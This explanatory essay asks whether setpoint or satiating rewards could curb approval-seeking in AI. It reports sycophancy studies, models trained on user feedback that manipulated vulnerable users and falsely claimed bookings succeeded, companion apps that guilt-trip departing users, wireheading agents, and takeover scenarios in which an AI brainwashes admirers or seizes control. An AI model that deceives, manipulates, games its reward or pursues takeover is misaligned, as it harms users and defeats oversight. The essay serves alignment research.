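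The limit on total reward helps explain this result. An uncoupled Possessor with high energy has a drive of only 0.05, so its total reward cannot exceed 0.05, however long the run lasts. It has almost nothing to gain by keeping the Partner alive, even though the Partner's death would end the run for both of them.

Coupled Possessors that could not observe the Partner passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. Those that could observe it passed food mainly when its energy was low. An agent with a setpoint for another's welfare can therefore still give too much if it cannot tell when the other has had enough.

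The pattern held when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, random accidents occasionally left one agent unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner, but uncoupled agents did not, even though either might have needed rescuing later.

In a final experiment, the Possessor saw only the Partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers. It learned how its own energy affected its expression and used that relationship to interpret the Partner's. In the corridor, coupled Possessors that also received information about the Partner as input kept both agents alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps with this training and about 1,100 to 1,200 without it. Uncoupled Possessors kept both alive for fewer than 400 steps with or without the training. The method worked because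 both agents expressed their needs in exactly the same way, so a Possessor would misread a partner whose expressions differed from its own.

The Possessor gains nothing from the Partner's company or approval, so it would go on feeding a Partner that disliked it. It also stops feeding the Partner when it can tell that the Partner has enough. An approval reward would instead lead the Possessor to do whatever made the Partner think well of it, which might not include feeding the Partner.

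### What simulations can prove

Mathematically, any agent whose reward is exactly the fall in its drive can collect only a limited total reward, whatever its environment and however clever it is. The simulations support weaker conclusions. If an agent learns to share food, its design and environment must be sufficient for sharing, but if 20 agents fail to learn it, sharing may be impossible for them, or the training may have been too short or the environment too simple. Yoshida and Man's results support coupling as a good way to produce helpful behaviour, but they don't prove that it is the only way.

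A simulation that matches an animal's behaviour also cannot show that the animal has a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin point out that a system with a settling point can be rewritten as one that reduces a drive. The mouse that settled at eight hours of company behaves as if it had a drive that is lowest at eight hours, whether or not its brain stores that number.

None of these studies put a setpoint agent and an agent with a fixed approval reward in the same world. That would be easy to do, and the experimenter could then apply the same test as for people, by making company and praise easier to get. The equations already predict the result when the agents measure everything correctly and their supply of company or praise is secure. It would be more informative to give the setpoint agent an unreliable sense of how much company it has had, or companions who sometimes leave without warning, and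 measure how much extra contact it collects as a precaution.

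## Language models trained on human approval

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn only partly from human approval. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it to imitate example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Human approval mostly comes in at the next stage, preference training.

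### From ratings to a training signal

People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. In the usual version, a gap of 1 between two scores means that about 73 per cent of people should prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the language model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with its reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's choices.

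The reward model's score depends only on the question and the answer, so unlike the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, it does not fall as approval accumulates. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. If four answers score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the algorithm reinforces the answer that scored 7, which is above the average of 6, and discourages the one that scored 5, which is below it. It would make exactly the same changes if the scores were 105, 106, 106 and 107, and it keeps no running total that could reach "enough".

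Training can still slow down when all four answers score the same, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, but a slightly more pleasing answer would restart it. Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which works rather like the penalty for each contact that stops an agent with diminishing returns. The premise that an AI's approval reward has no setpoint is therefore right about the standard methods, but approval is usually one signal among several. OpenAI also rates answers on whether they are correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior.

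### What the reward does to the model

A training algorithm uses a language model's score to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The model does not receive the score as part of the conversation, so a chatbot does not collect approval the way a simulated agent collects contact. After release the weights normally stay fixed, and in most conversations nobody calculates a reward. If a user clicks "thumbs up", the company may use the click to train a later version, but the click does not change the model that wrote the answer.

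Training that always favours approval could leave a model with a habit of agreeing but no desire for approval. In the same way, a gardener who keeps seeds only from the sweetest tomatoes will get sweeter tomatoes over the years without the tomatoes wanting to be sweet, even if the gardener never thinks they are sweet enough.

Training on human approval might give a language model a habit of agreeing, but a model is complex enough that it might also acquire a goal, such as helping the user, keeping her happy or getting high ratings. Any of these could produce the same flattering answer. One test would be to tell the model that a particular user gives low ratings to anyone who agrees with her. If the model still agreed with her, that would suggest a habit. If it began to disagree, it might be pursuing ratings, or it might be trying to give her the frank discussion she seems to want.

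Adding a setpoint to the training reward would therefore not necessarily give the finished model a sense of having had enough approval. A model trained without a setpoint might still act as if it had had enough, by imitating people who tire of compliments. Researchers could adapt Landau and Gewirtz's experiment by telling a model "well done" 4 times in one conversation and 60 times in another, then checking whether it flatters the user less after hearing it 60 times.

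### Flattery before preference training

If approval rewards were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

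The table shows the results for opinions. A model that agreed and disagreed with users equally often would score 50 per cent.

| Model | After pre-training on text | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models already agreed with users far more often than not before preference training. Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Sycophancy can therefore increase in a stage whose reward has nothing to do with approval.

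These results fit Byrnes's observation that language models learn to seek approval by imitating people. But much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may also have learned to flatter by copying systems that people had rewarded for flattery. Yang and colleagues could not trace this indirect influence, and the largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters.

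### What raters and judges reward

People prefer agreeable answers, though only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined three collections of people's choices between answers. In one of the most widely used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5 per cent of cases, less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was a little smaller in a second collection and almost disappeared in a third, which sampled people from five countries.

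The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing is helpful in those cases. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When people made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How well approval measures the quality of an answer therefore depends a lot on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

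Developers also use AI models as judges, and the judges' instructions can accidentally lead them to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked a model to write marking criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model using these criteria and another using criteria that favoured the opposite value.

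After 1,000 training steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained towards their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended, as one would expect from a reward that never satiates. But the effect depended on the values chosen. The team had picked ones that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and when it tried 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

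### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Competing signals had limited the model's pursuit of approval, much as competing needs seem to limit it in people.

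Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. User approval was already part of the training reward, so the users' response was unlikely to reveal a problem with that reward.

A limit on the reward would not reliably have prevented this, because it would restrict how much approval the model won without ensuring that the model earned it honestly. Suppose a candid answer gets a thumbs-up from 70 per cent of users and a flattering one gets it from 90 per cent. Diminishing returns would shrink the flattering answer's advantage without reversing it. A setpoint of 70 per cent would favour the candid answer, but only because that answer's approval rate happened to match it. For a hopeless business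 plan, the candid answer might please 40 per cent of users and the flattering one 70 per cent, and the same setpoint would then favour flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change is aimed at a better measure, but it would not limit how much satisfaction the model could seek.

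### Training on simulated users

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up signal and how much from the other changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the signal's effect by training a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, they reinforced the answers that got the best feedback, discouraged those that got the worst, and started again with the updated model.

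The model began with ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or steal. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their flight was booked or tried to talk them out of the trip. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

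In these experiments all the users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users giving such feedback. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish it from the original model.

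Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but to use another kind of deception more often, steering users away from making bookings.

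Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback, and the lies about bookings support that explanation. Each conversation lasted only two turns, so a model telling its first lie to get its first good rating had no time to receive too much approval. Even a reward that satiated would have reinforced that lie, because the user could not see that the booking had failed.

Satiation might have changed how the model treated the vulnerable 2 per cent. If the reward had levelled off once most users were happy, the model would have gained little by manipulating the rest, or by helping them. If the reward had levelled off separately for each user, the model would still have had an incentive to manipulate a vulnerable person until she had given enough approval.

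To look for signs of the trained model's aims, the team also let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered, although they had not trained it on such reasoning. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the client, and it was often willing to deceive clients for their supposed benefit. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives.

The model's reasoning mentioned approval less often than one might expect if it simply wanted approval, though written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues think that training taught the model to justify whatever had earned reward, and they compare this to motivated reasoning in people. Their results show that an approval reward can produce manipulation, but not whether the model wanted the approval.

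### Rewards for engagement

Some chatbots offer company more than answers, and their makers have reasons to reward engagement, meaning how much people use them. An engagement reward is closer to a connection reward than to an approval reward. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a user whose loneliness changed over time. Short-term comfort brought relief, but repeated comfort added to a hidden total of harm. They trained some agents to maximize engagement and others the user's long-term well-being. The engagement agents learned to provide immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state.

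The researchers built the conflict between comfort and well-being into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real companionship does harm. It does help separate the two possible faults. The harm came from repetition, so a limit on engagement would probably have reduced it. But an agent that stopped after enough engagement would still have had no reason to make the user less lonely. The other agents had a better goal because their reward depended on the user's condition, as in Yoshida and Man's experiments, where one agent's drive depended partly on another's energy.

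In commercial companion apps, the conflict appears when users try to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations across six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye.

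| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Much of this increase was explained by curiosity, not enjoyment. Replies that sounded needy or controlling also kept people talking, partly by making them angry enough to answer back.

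Engagement and approval can therefore conflict. In a later experiment, people who read a reply where the companion grabbed the user's arm rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. An approval reward might have discouraged that reply even though it increased engagement. The reward would probably not have discouraged the promise of one more thing, which did not increase people's intention to quit.

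A setpoint for contact might not have helped either. An AI companion with a target of an hour of conversation a day would be far short of it after only four exchanges, which would give it a strong incentive to keep the user talking. It might let the user leave more easily after a long evening of conversation.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether these replies come from a reward for engagement. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they might also come from developers' instructions or other kinds of training. The commercial incentive is clearer, because most of the apps make money from advertising or paid extras. More use can bring more revenue, and a company has no obvious point at which it has earned enough. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that designing for maximum engagement can exploit lonely users. Flourish, the one app with no manipulative replies, focuses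 on mental health and is owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. As far as anyone has reported, it avoided such replies without giving its chatbot a setpoint.

### How sycophantic are current models?

In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a comparison of advice from 11 models with advice from people. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports that people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The Stanford team also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

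The study also included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for any reward based on users' ratings, because flattery can raise the ratings users give.

Published rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users challenge their answers, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's challenge together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

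Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided another common problem by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They sent 3,298 messages to each of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. As far as is publicly known, none of these models had an approval reward that satiated, so the lack of satiation can't explain why their rates differed so much.

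Sycophancy also changed without any further training. When a short profile of the user preceded the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Each model's weights and past rewards were the same in these comparisons, so the models were responding to information about the user.

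In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations with its Claude models. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. The company reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

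Anthropic then created training examples based on the kinds of relationship conversation that had led Claude to flatter people. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in difficult tests of relationship advice. Anthropic did this by training the model towards better answers, without limiting the reward for approval.

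## Whether a setpoint would restrain an approval-seeking AI

Anthropic could reduce its models' flattery because people could recognise it in the answers. A much more capable AI that really wanted approval might get it in ways that nobody would notice. Byrnes considers this possibility in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines that researchers have built a "brain-like" AI, which learns as the human brain does, and that they ask him what its reward should be. He assumes that it could soon become far more capable than people, and that other groups will build similar systems within a year or two.

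Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist warn that if an AI this powerful had a human desire for admiration, it would brainwash people into becoming adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human can now. The pessimist argues with an imaginary optimist, and Byrnes's own view ends up somewhere between the two.

A setpoint would only partly restrain an approval-seeking AI. Suppose the AI wants the admiration of 1,000 people and counts any more as an error. It has no reason to brainwash the rest of humanity or to make its admirers capable of stronger admiration. But people who admire it for good reasons may change their minds, so an AI that tries to maintain a level of approval has good reason to prefer brainwashed admirers, who will not.

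### Pride instead of a limit

Byrnes is more concerned about how the AI gets approval than about how much it wants, and he does not propose limiting the amount. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A sufficiently capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever catch, so the thought of being caught would no longer restrain it. It might also escape the other limits on human approval-seeking, such as rivals and other people's patience.

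His remedy is to make the AI proud of being honest. He argues that he is honest mainly to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than from fear of exposure. He worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person would hardly mind, but he is happy to disagree with people in public when he is confident he is right, even though they may think less of him. People can also try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, which they can't manipulate into approving of them because it doesn't exist.

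An AI might acquire this pride by admiring a person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, and adopting the virtues that Hugh praises. But Hugh will sometimes praise an answer that only seems honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather start with a liking that has nothing to do with approval. Someone who loves wine may come to admire wine experts and then take pride in being one. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and take pride in doing so too.

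This kind of pride would give the AI a reason to refuse approval it had not earned, which a setpoint would not, but the pride might not last. Byrnes's pessimist points out that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, though one politician is not much evidence. The AI might also gradually change society's norms until whatever it wanted to do counted as virtuous. Byrnes thinks an AI with foresight could notice this and object to it, but nobody has tested the plan. Although it is currently his favourite, he expects it to fail and thinks the whole scenario would probably end in human extinction.

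He sees no use for a loneliness drive in such an AI, so he would leave out the human social drive with the best evidence of satiation.

### Should care for others have a limit?

Byrnes would give the AI another human motive, which he calls Sympathy Reward. It is positive when a friend feels pleasure and negative when a friend suffers. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. He includes Approval Reward partly to counter this, because it leads people to respect norms and other people's preferences.

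Jacob Cannell, who has debated human motivation with Byrnes online, thinks hunger, thirst and other innate drives saturate quickly and explain little of what people do with their lives. He gives more weight to curiosity, the desire to influence what happens, and altruism. In his view, altruism does not really saturate, because other people's welfare becomes part of what a person fundamentally wants. He thinks AI will need something similar.

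If Cannell is right about altruism, a setpoint would be a bad model for an AI's concern for people. A nurse whose concern ran out after ten patients would neglect the eleventh. But each patient can have enough care. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent that could observe its partner's energy mostly stopped feeding the partner once the partner had enough. An AI could have a similar limit for each person and no limit on how many people it wanted to help. The limit for each person would also weaken the AI's motive to put people on heroin drips, because pleasure above the target would count as an error, though a smaller dose might still be the easiest way to reach the target.

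In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry and colleagues (2025) suggest applying limits more broadly, by calculating how often an AI can repeat each behaviour before the harm outweighs the benefit. An office worker might need five paperclips, for example, and a sixth would only cost money and take up space. They think even generosity has such a limit, because someone who gives too much will have nothing left to give. This is a good reason to pace generosity, but running out of money may not make a donor care any less.

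Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about why people want status. Cannell thinks they want it because it brings influence, while Byrnes thinks the desire for status is partly a drive of its own, which then leads people to want power. If Byrnes is right, an AI that had enough approval would lose one reason to seek power. If Cannell is right, it could still want influence for other purposes, so a setpoint for approval would restrain it much less.

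### Language models with a target to keep

Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have proposed tests of homeostatic goals in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The argument for such goals is that an agent has less incentive to take extreme actions if it gains nothing beyond a certain point. For goals with no natural target, such as accumulating resources, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) recommends diminishing returns instead, which encourage an agent to divide its effort between goals.

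Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the number changed at random by between −5 and 3, and the model decided how much to add. It could not subtract, so if the number was too high, it had to wait for it to fall. The model earned a point for every unit it added. If the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of the gap. The prompt explained the task and included all earlier steps and rewards.

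Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one number to manage. When they had two independent numbers, each with a target of 100, they repeatedly let one rise far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers close to their targets for about 40 steps, then pushed one to 227 above its target. In another, it added more and more, up to 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. Adding 325 units earned it 325 points, but by then the penalty was more than 100,000 points a step.

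The models also did badly when they had to divide ten units between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it gave all ten to the same goal. By the end, another ten units earned about 0.9 points on that goal but would have earned about 6.3 on the other. Telling the models to balance the goals helped but did not eliminate the problem.

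Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or fallen back on maximising when they were uncertain. They did not test these explanations or report how often each failure occurred. Because they did not train the models on the rewards, their results concern how well a model follows a limit described to it and don't show whether training with a limited reward would give it a lasting sense of "enough".

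Better models may not fail in the same way. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), AI models shared a simulated fishery for 12 months. GPT-4o mini used up the fish within a month or two, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going throughout. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

### Agents that could satisfy themselves

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a satiating reward and then gave them an easy way to reach satiation. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small gridworld within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with more for getting there sooner.

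Each agent also had three needs, which grew over time. Seeing something new reduced the need to explore, picking up an object reduced the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door reduced the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent's extra reward was the fall in this drive. All three needs started at 0.5, so the starting drive was 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, an agent could earn no more than the starting drive from its needs alone.

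In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. This was a simple form of wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with the signal or its inputs. An agent that used the reset and also reached the goal could do much better than one that only kept its needs low. In the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the best plans used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46 in total.

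Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts near the end of training. Across runs, Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
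|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Slow | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fast | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Fast | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All settings | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In a second task, the agents solved all 20 runs without the reset and none with it.

With slow growth and rescaling on, agents without needs solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the reset lowered it to 1. The needs had helped because satisfying them usually meant making progress, such as picking up the key, but with the reset it no longer did.

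The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they did not press the reset over and over. Depending on the setting, they used it in 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for choosing among the seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most attempts but rarely opened the door.

Almost all the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned to do it reliably. Metoyer suggests that this was because near-random behaviour already satisfied the needs well enough. Random choices would reset the needs about 91 times in 640 steps, and so could collect most of the available 0.75. The frequent small rewards from resetting might then keep the agents from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer has not tested this explanation.

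A large enough penalty for using the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, agents completed the task in only 3 of 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 they completed it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would not be enough. Some agents still used the reset occasionally at 0.1, but it no longer kept them from the task.

### What the gridworld failures imply

Metoyer's results show that a limit on total reward does not guarantee that an agent learns its task. The limit made ignoring the task a bad strategy, but the learning algorithm did not find a better one. An AI rewarded for reaching a target level of approval might similarly fail to learn to help people if it could easily generate approval for itself, for example by praising its work through fake accounts.

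The results do not show that agents prefer satisfaction to achievement, or that a more capable AI would make the same mistake. A better learner might use the reset once and then go straight to the goal. Metoyer tested only one algorithm on two simple tasks, with nearly the same settings throughout, and the agents could always use the reset. No agent had to deceive anyone to satisfy its needs.

Another of Metoyer's comparisons favours satiation. Some agents had no reset but received a fixed bonus every time they picked up an object or opened or closed a door. With rescaling off, all 20 exploited the bonus, picking up objects about 297 times per attempt. None of the 40 satiating agents trained without rescaling or a reset did this, and all of them solved the task. With rescaling on, however, 9 of the 20 satiating agents with fast-growing needs repeated actions such as picking up and dropping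 the key. A satiating reward can reduce this kind of exploitation, but how well it works depends on how the agents are trained.

The success of the small penalty is encouraging, but it would be harder to reproduce in an AI that wanted approval. Metoyer's program could detect every use of the reset, whereas a company would have to find each fake review, misleading answer or manipulated user before it could penalise the AI. A capable AI would escape the penalty if it hid its methods.

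Improving the detector so that only real approval counts would stop an AI from satisfying itself with fake accounts, just as a better face detector would have stopped a toy cow from satisfying the robot Kismet. The improved detector would still count approval from a successfully brainwashed person, because the person does feel it. To exclude that approval, the detector would have to judge how the AI won it as well as whether somebody approved.

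### Seeking control in order to have enough

An agent at its setpoint can still want to protect what it has, like the agent with plenty of contact that faced a 1 per cent risk of losing it all. In a related argument, Stuart Armstrong says that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough, might turn itself into a maximiser because a maximiser is likely to exceed the satisficer's threshold.

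Suppose that having enough approval is worth 1 to an AI and having too little is worth 0. It expects a 95 per cent chance of having enough if it behaves well and a 90 per cent chance if it tries to seize control, so it behaves well. Now suppose a second AI gets a fixed reward for every admirer, and could have 1,000 by behaving well or 8 billion by taking over. It would attempt a takeover even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because that chance is worth 8,000 admirers on average. Limiting how much approval an AI wants therefore makes a risky takeover much less tempting. But if trying to seize control gave the first AI a 99 per cent chance of having enough approval, it would try too.

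William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley rely on a similar effect in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose training AIs to value extra money and other resources less the more they have, and then paying them to cooperate. In their main example, wealth of *w* dollars has a utility of

1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This reward rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so it is bounded without having a setpoint. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 per cent chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. A payment of about $394 is then enough for it to cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe. MacAskill and Thornley accept that their plan would fail with an AI that was almost certain of taking over. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first and use those AIs' work to align later ones.

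The paper also considers whether a cautious AI might take over to protect itself from future disasters. It argues that a small payment would usually be more attractive, because the AI would achieve a little of what it wanted even if disaster came later. With $394, the AI already has about 98 per cent of the utility that any amount of money could give it. This argument is less convincing for an AI that has to maintain a level of approval, because the benefit of money spent today lasts, while today's approval does not meet a need that returns tomorrow.

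An AI can also be too easily satisfied. MacAskill and Thornley point out that if its utility levelled off much sooner, it would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 for cooperating. An AI that needed very little approval might likewise prefer a small lie that was almost sure to please to an honest answer that might not.

### Byrnes's objection to cautious AI

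A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested to Byrnes that AI should be made risk-averse. Byrnes replied that the same caution that stops an AI from rebelling could also make it tell people what they want to hear.

In his example, a company asks its AI how to protect the world from a dangerous AI that someone else may soon build. The company's AI has three options. It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It can give advice that sounds good but will not work, and collect $500 before disaster strikes. Or it can give honest advice, which people may reject. An AI that cares enough about a guaranteed $500 to give up a chance at control also has a reason to give the pleasing advice. And if honest advice has less than a 50 per cent chance of working, the AI does better by rebelling than by being honest.

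The reader answered that people could let the AI carry out its plan without their approval, so that honest work would almost certainly succeed. Byrnes thinks this would remove the other safeguard, because an AI free to act without human checks could take what it wanted at no risk and wouldn't need the company's payments. The reader disagreed because the proposed AI would stay just as cautious however rich it became, but caution does little to prevent a takeover that carries no risk.

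For work that is hard to evaluate, MacAskill and Thornley suggest audits, criticism from a different AI, and delaying payment until people can judge the results. These methods could work well for many tasks, but Byrnes's example is unusually difficult because the first clear sign of bad advice might be a catastrophe that leaves nobody to withhold payment.

### Whether a sated agent would keep helping

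An AI that helps people only to win their approval has no reason to help once it has enough. MacAskill and Thornley discuss a similar worry, that risk-averse AIs might work less hard as they get richer. They reply that diminishing utility does not imply diminishing effort. Their AI gains more utility going from $10 to $11 than from $1,000 to $1,001, so it prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. That preference does not determine how hard the AI will work for another dollar. Rich people often work less hard for a dollar because they dislike the effort, and MacAskill and Thornley think developers could train AIs not to share that dislike.

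They are right about an AI that gives up nothing by working. But if helping one person takes time or computing power that the AI could use for another goal, a smaller gain may no longer be worth giving those up. This is why the agent with diminishing returns stopped after its tenth contact.

A setpoint creates a further problem, even for an AI with no aversion to effort. Suppose an AI's setpoint is 100 thumbs-ups a day and it has received them all by noon. Another good answer would probably earn a 101st and overshoot the setpoint, so the AI has a reason to answer badly. With a cap, a 101st would make no difference, so the AI would have no approval-based reason to answer well or badly. A setpoint would therefore be worse than a cap for users who ask for help after the AI has reached 100.

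Developers could avoid this by rewarding helpfulness separately. MacAskill and Thornley give the example of hedge-fund traders, who are usually cautious with their own money but get bonuses that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's. An AI could likewise have a limited desire for approval and an unlimited desire to help. It would keep giving good answers in the afternoon as long as its desire to help outweighed the penalty for extra approval. But in the morning, while it was still short of 100 thumbs-ups, it would have as much reason to flatter people as an AI with no setpoint.
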